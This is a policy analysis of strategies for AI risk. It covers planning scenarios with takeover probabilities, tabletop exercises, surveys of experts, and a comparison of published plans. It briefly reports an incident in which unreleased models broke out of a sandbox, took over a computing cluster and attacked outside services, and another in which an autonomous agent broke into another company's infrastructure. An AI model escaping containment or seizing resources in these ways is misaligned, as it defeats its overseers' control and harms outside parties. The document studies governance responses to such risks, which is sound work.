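- **Security that can resist theft by foreign states** keeps model weights safe, but it could also let a company make a large advance in secret.
- **Preparing to sabotage rival data centres** might buy time, or might provoke a preventive attack.
- **Export controls on chips** deny China compute, but they encourage smuggling and a Chinese chip industry.
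- **Export controls on chip-making machines** delay that industry, though they may strengthen it in the long run.
- **A government-run "Manhattan Project"** could end the race between American companies, but it would concentrate power.

Most of these policies strengthen the United States in a race with China, and the value of that depends on which country is blocking a deal. If it is China, American strength may persuade it to negotiate, but if it is the United States, a stronger position gives it less reason to. The verdict on the chip policy also depends on Marsh's belief that a deal would be far better than a race. Someone who thinks a deal is impossible would see much less value in preparing to verify one.

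### Planning for little political will

Marsh sorts futures by how seriously governments and companies take the danger. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out a similar scheme with explicit odds of disaster. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans, each needing less political will than the one before:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of slow, controlled development with heavy investment in safety.
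- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AI systems in a rough-and-ready way.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a largely indifferent company does what it can with limited compute.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the task is to build political will.

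Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each situation is, he concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. This gives a large role to the staff and leaders of AI companies.

A planner might neglect the best future if it is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and Plan D a 40% chance. Removing the entire 7% risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points, while cutting the risk under Plan D by just two points would lower it by 0.8.

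The same arithmetic can favour trying to change which future arrives. On Greenblatt's figures, an effort that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. Marsh also thinks C and D are the most likely plans but mainly wants to shift the world towards A and B. The choice depends on whether a given effort can do more to create political will or to make good use of the little that exists.

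In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens argues against relying on any single path. He counts eight conditions that must all hold for the safety plan Google published in April 2025 to work. For example, AI must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities, Google must devote enough compute to safety research, and AI short of superintelligence must be able to work out how to align its successors.

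If a plan depends on eight independent conditions, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 80% each, it is about 17%. For all eight to have an 80% chance of holding together, each would need a chance of about 97%.

Dickens prefers plans that can succeed if any one of several conditions holds. If three independent measures each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. Google's plan partly fits this description, since it aims both to keep models from pursuing bad goals and to limit the damage if they do.

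These figures depend heavily on independence. If the eight conditions always held or failed together, the plan would have a 90% chance of success. If the three measures always failed together, having three would be no better than having one. Pursuing several measures also leaves fewer resources for each. If splitting a budget three ways cut each measure's chance of working from 50% to 20%, the chance that at least one worked would be 49%, slightly lower than if the whole budget went to one measure.

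### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials who face an invented crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of these about AGI. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the US president. First they learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Those most worried about safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. Participants also stressed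 that the government needed to be able to judge technical claims about AI for itself.

Another scenario began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, which caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of it with 119 participants, whose top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes a third scenario, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which a key need was to establish who was behind the attack.

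*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that came closer to testing a policy in two different futures. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet ministers. In the first round, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had funded the model's developer, which gave ministers some leverage, but acting against the company meant admitting their own failure. In the second round, a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, and ministers no longer had that leverage.

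The officials spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also wanted independent experts who could evaluate a model, because they had been relying on the developer's account of its risks.

Exercises like these can show that officials lacked something when they wanted it, but not that having it would have changed the outcome, because the organisers decide what happens in the next round. The requests also tend to follow the plot. Players facing a virus asked for biological surveillance, and players facing cyberattacks asked for reviews of cyberdefence. The wish for independent technical judgement is somewhat better evidence, since it came up in both the Two Moonshots runs and the European ones, which had different plots and players, though RAND staff helped design both.

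### Checking scenarios against events

Scenario writers usually say they aim to prepare people, not to predict, so they aren't proved wrong when a scenario doesn't happen. But a set of scenarios can still prepare people for the wrong thing. As Mengesha and colleagues recount, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the government's 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them.

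AI scenarios are more recent, but some already contain details that people can check. In "Plateau", one of the futures in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, AI models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning, a shortage of data holds back progress, and American investment stalls. The team finished its work in April 2025. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was reporting that AI surpassed experts in certain domains and that external funding for AI companies had grown by over 200% in 2025. It also cited measurements showing that the longest software tasks leading models could complete about half the time had grown from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

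Plateau was one of several futures, so we can infer little about the others from its early miss. The miss does weaken the case for any goal favored mainly because it did well in Plateau. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that planners agree in advance on signposts, meaning developments that would make them reopen the scenarios and their ratings. The American planning scenarios had no agreed signposts, and a set from the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

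## What surveys of strategists and experts found

Strategists can also look for good goals by asking well-informed people what they would support. Since 2022, researchers and funders have surveyed AI strategists, AI researchers, national security officials and foreign policy experts. One of these surveys asked directly about intermediate goals. Most of the others asked about related topics, such as what AI companies should do, which research deserves funding, or what the world will look like in 2035.

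### A survey of 53 goals

The survey directly about intermediate goals is the one Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022, commissioned by Open Philanthropy. MichaelA and MaxRa wrote to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist standpoint, and 107 replied. They asked respondents how they would feel about funding going towards each of 53 goals. They also asked for each person's theory of victory, any goals missing from the list, and estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and the likely date of transformative AI.

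A lukewarm answer could reflect doubt about a goal's reach, size or sign, or only a belief that the goal already has enough money.

Rethink Priorities has published the survey's design but not its ratings. The ratings are in a shared folder that readers at first had to request access to. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed. Conditions still apply to sharing its contents, including the scores for individual goals.

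The survey also predates ChatGPT. MichaelA later warned that readers might notice odd omissions, since events had opened up policy options that hardly existed in 2022. Two training programmes put the results on their reading lists anyway, and one newcomer to the field valued the survey's list for showing how many options there were, a use that doesn't depend on the ratings being right.

### What experts wanted from AI companies

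In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked more narrowly what companies trying to build AGI should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that they chose 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society for their expertise and availability, and that 51 responded. Respondents rated 50 statements on this question from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2).

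Seven practices each had the support of 98% of those who rated them: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, attacks by outside "red teams" to find flaws, restrictions on use, monitoring after release, and internal review before publishing research. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a practice and under 5% disagreed. Only 16% disagreed with the most disputed statement, that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing one. Company staff agreed most strongly, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

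The wording made agreement easy. For instance, one statement said companies should take "adequate measures" against espionage, and another said they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Some practices that named a specific action ranked lower. Registering large training runs with a government came 43rd and telling a government before a release came 46th, though outside audits, which are also fairly specific, came third.

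In 2024 another team asked 76 experts about 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale harm from AI. Depending on the harm, between 70% and 91% judged safety incident reporting effective, and between 62% and 87% said the same of third-party audits. GovAI's survey could not have shown that 25-point spread for audits, because it had only one question about each practice and did not name a harm. Both teams wrote for officials who were still working out the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, and their results are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

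### Asking directly about harm

Neither survey included a question about whether a practice might make the world worse. Open Philanthropy considered almost exactly that question about its own plans in 2023. A staff member wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do, but expected the work to speed up AI somewhat, by revealing commercial uses or helping researchers improve their systems. She thought the benefits outweighed this, but she worried about the unilateralist's curse, where several people can each take an action alone and the one who most overrates it tends to go ahead, even when most of the others think it harmful.

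She therefore wrote to 47 senior people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI, and tried to include the main schools of thought. Of the 30 who replied, 11 thought the grants would be positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and none chose the most negative answer. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority of the 47 (25) would still have been in favour. However, the email came with the proposer's own case for the grants, and some respondents worked for the funder.

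The comments are more useful than the count because they include conditions that a rating of the goal "measure AI capabilities" would leave out. The respondent who leaned positive but felt torn would have objected to a $5 million training run that taught frontier models to act in many game environments, but thought that projects under about $1 million were probably good. One of those who had no idea feared that capability tests would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do when a test found something dangerous. Whether the work helps or harms depends on what the grants pay for in the first case, and on whether anyone is ready to act on the results in the second.

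About a third of the respondents felt torn at first, but most of them ended up with a positive view. Respondents were told to ignore opportunity cost, or what else the money and staff time could have achieved. One who answered "positive" thought there was about a 50% chance that the proposer had something better to do.

### Where strategists would put more resources in 2026

The newest survey of strategists was conducted in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They published the answers of the 59 people who gave permission.

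Respondents most strongly supported work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, for example by making an authoritarian state permanent. This work averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. Work on "better futures", which is about how good the future will be if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, long the field's central concern, averaged −0.14.

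That last average describes hardly anyone's view. People who expected an even chance of AGI by 2032 or sooner leaned towards more resources for the problem, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The median date was 2033, so the group split near its middle. A funder who read only the average would mistake this disagreement for lukewarm support.

The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15%. One respondent explained their choices by saying that the community should prepare now so that a serious but survivable crisis leads to a strong response. Attendees expressed similar views in essays they wrote for the meeting.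 Many agreed that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight and systematic transparency, and several proposed crisis plans.

The question was about extra resources, so technical research's tenth place doesn't imply a low opinion of it. Someone who thinks it matters most may also think it already gets its share. One critic pointed out that the question could be read in two ways. Some people may have assumed a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed one and had to mark something down. With a fixed budget, a score of −0.14 is unremarkable.

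The same critic objected that the choice of attendees and reading had influenced the results. The organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas, and some widely read essays at the meeting promoted work on AI-enabled takeover as a priority. The survey then found that leaders thought it a priority. An organiser agreed that there was a real effect but thought the critic overstated it, since many attendees had probably answered before they read the essays, and other attendees had voted those essays up. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the meeting might have missed, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, but an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

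### What researchers would work on

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to invite 515 technical researchers to rate up to 105 research areas, and 53 did. Respondents gave each area they knew two scores from 1 to 5. The first was for importance, meaning whether solving it would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and the second was for tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. An area's "promise" was its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score.

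The study of how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a promise score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average importance would have been 4.67 and its promise about 19.8, dropping it to third. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored slightly lower, at 19.70, but nine people rated it on each measure, so that result deserves somewhat more trust. O'Brien and colleagues call the ranking directional.

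Experts also rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable on that budget. Several concern the security of AI systems, such as access control and supply-chain integrity. A funder with $10 million would rank these low, but a government with a hundred times as much might put them first. The survey excluded governance by design. Its participants were recruited mainly from researchers who had written important papers in each area, so many were rating their own line of work.

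Interviews get fewer responses than surveys but show more of the reasoning. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees disagreed over whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if an AI system crossed them. Almost all favoured measures based on transparency, and some explained why particular remedies might be worse than the problem.

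The broad support for transparency fits the 2024 results on incident reporting and the essays at the 2026 summit. This agreement is more informative than agreement among the strategists' surveys because these groups overlap less than the respondents to those surveys do, though people may mean different things by "transparency".

For MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report*, interviewers asked 48 experts at AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other organisations which projects would have a substantial impact within two years if money and talent were unlimited. The experts' answers yielded 208 proposals in eight areas, from alignment research to crisis preparation. The open question let them suggest options that a fixed list would have left out. But the results don't show how much support each proposal has, because the experts weren't asked about each other's proposals.

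### Officials and foreign policy experts

All of these respondents work on AI for a living, but most officials, who would have to carry out many of the goals, do not. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners from 30 April to 15 July 2026. They included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 93% had engaged with AI policy (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

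IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Among the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce AI's cybersecurity risks. Among 42 nuclear and weapons specialists, 72% wanted confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how states use AI in nuclear command. Respondents doubted that norms and other diplomatic measures would reduce risk much, although more than a third called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning".

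In written answers, respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and depend on what companies tell them. One wrote that the government had "no independent capacity for evaluation". Players in RAND's exercises had also asked for such a capacity, but the practitioners were describing their own workplaces, which is better evidence that it is missing.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey. The results may also have become outdated quickly. Mauro quotes the survey's lead author as saying the survey closed just before an autonomous AI agent broke into another company's infrastructure. IST expects such incidents would have influenced the answers.

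The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that over 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep pace. The experts saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, and more than 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. Strategists can use such forecasts to judge whether a goal is achievable. If the experts are right about the trigger, it makes sense to have legislation and inspection methods ready before an accident, since there may be little time afterwards.

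A third kind of survey ranks dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They thought pragmatic measures would reduce the worst risks but leave several above 10%. One panellist, quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, called the centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits. The panel ranked this risk among the most important, as the strategists at the summit had. But a ranking of dangers isn't enough to decide which goals to pursue, since the worst danger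 may be one that nobody knows how to reduce.

### Who answers, and what an average hides

The strategists' surveys draw on a small group of people. Michael Aird, who ran the Rethink Priorities survey under the name MichaelA, also answered Open Philanthropy's survey and made suggestions for GovAI's. Muehlhauser answered both the Open Philanthropy and GovAI surveys. Of the 33 respondents Schuett and colleagues name, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and three worked for or advised Open Philanthropy.

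The people surveyed know the subject, and a survey without them would be worse. But they read the same essays and talk to one another, so agreement among 50 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who reached the same view separately. The group also includes funders. Researchers who depend on a funder may come to share its priorities, and the funder may then treat their answers as independent support.

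Members of the online rationalist community, which has long debated the dangers of AI, gave different answers. In the *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, they leaned towards a global pause, either now or soon. Whether "specialists" support a pause therefore depends on who counts as a specialist.

Averages can also mislead, especially for a goal that might do harm. Suppose 100 people rate two goals from −2 to +2. For the first, 52 people give +1 and 48 give 0. For the second, 84 give +1 and 16 give −2. Both goals average +0.52, but 16 people expect the second to do serious damage. They may be wrong, or they may be the only ones who have worked through a particular failure. Open Philanthropy's survey handled this better than most because it counted negative answers separately and published some of the reasons for them.

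### Polling or reasoning backwards

One critic argued in an online discussion of AI governance that surveys are the wrong tool for finding valuable intermediate goals. The critic proposed starting from an end, such as humanity surviving AI, and working backwards. Strategists would look for the main barriers, gather information on the available options, and invite others to attack the resulting ideas. On this view, the aim is to discover goals and obstacles that nobody has noticed, which a poll about known goals can't do. The critic acknowledged that surveys can create common knowledge, so that people know what others think and know that the others know it too.

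Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact.

The first objection is right that a practice may be useless even if 98% of experts support it, and none of these surveys followed up to see whether the favoured measures worked. But the objection partly misses the surveys' purpose. MichaelA and MaxRa hoped their results would broaden the options people consider and help direct further work on assessing them. They also asked for goals missing from their list, and GovAI's respondents proposed 50 practices beyond the 50 they had rated. Reasoning backwards requires an end to start from, and strategists don't share one. A survey that records both the goal and the theory of victory behind it can show where this disagreement leads them to incompatible goals.

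The two methods can also check each other. If a chain of reasoning points to a goal that most specialists think is harmful, either the reasoning has a flaw or the specialists have missed something, and asking for their reasons is an easy way to find out which. Group drafting is less useful for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of revision based on comments from researchers, companies and governments, with the aim of recording points of broad consensus. Policymakers get a text that many people can accept, but readers can't tell from it how many participants held a minority view, or why.

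## Goals that rival views of AI and rival plans share

People can support the same policy without agreeing on why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges and legislators often rely on such agreements because they have to decide cases and pass laws before anyone settles the principles behind them. In 1948, for example, governments with very different religions and ideologies accepted the list of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

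In 2021 two AI policy researchers suggested such agreements as a way for people worried about AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with people worried about much more capable future systems. Both groups might want to curb AI-generated disinformation, one to protect the next election and the other so that people can still think clearly about higher-stakes decisions later. The researchers recommended the approach where a decision is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Both conditions hold for the dispute about how the AI transition should end.

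When both sides support a measure for their own reasons, each expects it to do more good than harm, given its own worldview. New evidence can end the agreement by changing one side's estimate of the odds. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, after scientists who opposed such systems had influenced officials' thinking about deterrence. The United States withdrew in 2002 because its government wanted defences against smaller hostile states and no longer accepted the case against missile defence that had persuaded it in 1972.

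Other agreements fail because they are too vague to act on. The two researchers also warned that agreeing quickly on one policy can end a discussion early, when continuing it would have led both sides to prefer a different one.

### Two opposed forecasts, six shared policies

AI policy has had one demanding test of the idea that rival views can share goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a few years, once it automates AI research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also expect AI to change the world, but only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it.

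In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The essay endorses six policies. For three of them, on alignment, critical systems and secret progress, it explains how its authors' reasons differ. It gives mostly joint reasons for the other three, and the table divides those reasons according to each side's general outlook.

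| Shared policy | Why the *AI 2027* authors want it | Why the *Normal Technology* authors want it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research, and build controls that work even if alignment fails | Controls can contain weaker systems, but strong AI will be safe only if people solve alignment | Alignment helps, but other controls will also help manage AI's effects |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own | Nobody can yet show that AI deserves such trust, though that may change | People should go on controlling AI and deciding how to use it |
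| Require transparency and outside audits, and protect whistleblowers | Outsiders need to notice dangerous systems early | Good policy needs evidence about AI, however fast it advances |
| Build technical expertise in government | Officials may have little time to react | Officials need to follow how AI spreads and organise defences outside AI companies |
| Let AI spread through the economy | Wide use teaches people about AI's strengths and risks | The benefits come only through use, and defenders can use AI too |
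| Watch for rapid progress in secret | AI research may start to feed on itself | Bottlenecks will probably prevent that, but secrecy hampers oversight either way |

Some of these agreements look more durable than others. The one on critical systems covers current AI, and the *AI 2027* team thinks it may later make sense to let AI make important decisions once it has been rigorously shown to be safe. The team also regards AI as a normal technology only until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top human experts do, but faster and cheaper. If a company announced such a system, the two groups could quickly disagree about whether businesses should adopt it. The agreements on transparency and government expertise seem more likely to last, since faster progress would give both groups more reason to want them.

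### What happened to the shared forecasts

The same essay contains forecasts that both groups accepted. Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029 people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* group only barely agreed, since its median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The forecast about science was out of date within a year. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%.

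Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report a less favorable result in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They tested whether frontier AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The two findings are compatible because the safety project gave the models a score to raise, while the reviewers had to judge whether a paper was any good. By late 2026 AI could make discoveries where success was easy to check, and the debate had moved to research where success is hard to check.

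The sceptics' position has also moved. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they rarely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI, because they expected obstacles outside the laboratory to stop it from producing superintelligence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan argued that the normal-technology framework holds unless and until something like self-improvement causes a sharp break. By November, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were founding STABL, a non-profit with measuring progress towards self-improvement as the first item on its research agenda.

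Kapoor and colleagues now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on aligning every model or restricting who has one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They criticise people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to achieve safety, though they accept that a slowdown can provide valuable time.

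The failed forecast did little to weaken the case for the shared policies, because most of them never depended on it. The essay had argued that transparency would help even if AI never improved itself, and an incident in July 2026 supported this. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. People who fear an intelligence explosion and people who fear ordinary corporate carelessness can both object to that gap.

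Agreement on how to limit AI is harder to reach, because the answer depends more on the forecasts. In the same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues note that pacing could mean many things and propose a conditional version. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would face incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, resilience or new uses of existing AI.

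A rule like this makes the policy depend on the question in dispute, so people on both sides can accept it. A sceptic who thinks AI research will never speed up that much expects the rule never to apply, while someone else may expect a company to cross the threshold next year. They would still have to agree on where the threshold lies and who measures it, and a sceptic who suspects that regulators will set it low has good reason to refuse.

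### Six published plans

Two groups can agree on a list of policies even if neither has a plan that uses them. Published plans show which goals their authors would depend on.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed story about a course of action called Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, while companies publish all their AI research and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would.

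Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The coalition would check compliance largely by tracking AI chips and how they are used.

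*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. The threat of sabotage by rivals would discourage states from making a bid for AI dominance. The plan also includes tight control of chips and model weights to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a playbook rather than a single plan. It covers alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI project, and information security. He thought humanity might succeed or fail by default, and that progress on any of the four would improve the odds of success.

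*Radical Optionality*, a plan for keeping choices open, recommends that governments build regulatory capacity as soon as possible through reporting rules, powers to gather information and protection for whistleblowers, without creating large barriers to innovation. It argues that if transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good outcome even slightly is worth doing.

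In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, with many institutions maintaining their own defences. They argue against limiting who can build or hold powerful AI because they expect such limits to be hard to enforce and to concentrate power.

The table compares the plans on six intermediate goals. A plan "requires" a goal if it would probably fail without it, "welcomes" a goal if it would benefit from it but does not depend on it, "ignores" a goal that has little or no role in it, and "opposes" a goal if it works against it. The coding is this report's interpretation of the plans, and the people who wrote them might dispute some of it.

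| Plan | Expertise in government | Disclosure by developers | Secure model weights | Accountable chips | Verification tools | International channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* | Requires | Requires | Welcomes | Requires | Requires | Requires |
| MIRI draft agreement | Requires | Requires | Welcomes | Requires | Requires | Requires |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Requires | Welcomes | Requires | Requires | Welcomes | Requires |
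| Karnofsky's playbook | Welcomes | Welcomes | Welcomes | Ignores | Welcomes | Ignores |
| *Radical Optionality* | Requires | Requires | Welcomes | Welcomes | Welcomes | Welcomes |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Requires | Requires | Ignores | Opposes, if used to restrict access | Ignores | Ignores |

Government expertise has the most support, with five plans that require it and one that welcomes it. Karnofsky's row contains no "requires" because his playbook treats each measure as a way to improve the odds and doesn't depend on any one of them.

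Disclosure is another shared goal, but the plans mean different things by it. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, frontier companies would have to open-source their algorithms and provide access to their models. *Radical Optionality* proposes much less, mainly reports that governments can collect and share securely. The MIRI agreement would require companies to open their data centres to inspectors. Published algorithms would be of little use under it, since it bans much of the research that produces them. A joint campaign for disclosure would therefore lose supporters once legislators asked who should have access to what.

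Shared goals can also conflict. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that publishing all AI research is to some extent the opposite of protecting it from hackers. Nobody can make a published algorithm secret again, so the reader preferred plans that people can amend later. Companies could pursue both goals by publishing their algorithms and guarding their weights, but protecting the weights would then achieve less, because anyone with enough compute could use the published methods to train a similar model.

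The plans differ most over chips. Three of them need governments to know where advanced chips are, but for different purposes. *AI 2040* would use the information to let companies in many countries advance together under supervision, the MIRI agreement would use it to stop them from advancing, and *Superintelligence Strategy* would use it to keep chips away from terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object less to a register of chips than to the restrictions it makes possible. A register could therefore win wide support at first and lose some of it once a government announced its purpose.

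### A list designed to be low-regret

Planners can also look directly for measures that suit many futures, without first writing a plan. Fist and colleagues did this in August 2026 for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Their 23 low-regret recommendations concern the automation of AI research, and they set five criteria for any such measure. It should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
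- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

The third criterion resembles the standard of being good in every future, but it allows a small loss if the danger never appears. None of the five criteria measures regret in the technical sense.

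Seven of the recommendations are meant to extend America's lead in AI, and six would speed up development of verification technology. Three concern the government's capacity to understand AI, and there are two each on transparency, resilience and international cooperation. The last is for a government agency to write guidelines for managing very rapid progress.

The verification and capacity items fit well with other plans. They serve much the same purposes as the two policies Marsh was most comfortable with, a congressional committee on AGI and a registry of chips. The items on America's lead are harder to call low-regret. They include tighter export controls on chips and chip-making machines, which Fist and colleagues favour because a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage. Marsh had doubts about both kinds of control. *AI 2040* also calls for companies in other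 countries to catch up, and export controls are meant to stop some of them from doing so.

*Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a follow-up post to *AI 2040*, criticises proposals that try to fit many possible futures. Larsen argues that such proposals stay abstract, which makes their trade-offs harder to see and their contradictions easier to miss. This criticism only partly applies to the list of 23, which names agencies, bills and in one case a minimum budget. But the list doesn't include a scenario showing how the world might respond if the government adopted all 23. Such a scenario might show, for example, whether China would take part in joint work on verification while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

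### How much recurrence proves

Agreement among these plans is weaker evidence for a goal than it would be if they had been written independently. Their authors read and work with one another, so a mistake in one widely read document can easily spread to the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote both *Common Ground* and *AI 2040*, and Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote both *Common Ground* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Larsen links to *Superintelligence Strategy* and several other rival plans.

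Agreement among plans is stronger evidence that a goal is good when the planners judged it independently. If a planner would include a good goal 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, each appearance doubles the odds that the goal is good. Starting from even odds, six independent appearances raise the probability to about 98%. If the six plans reflect only two independent judgements, the probability is 80%.

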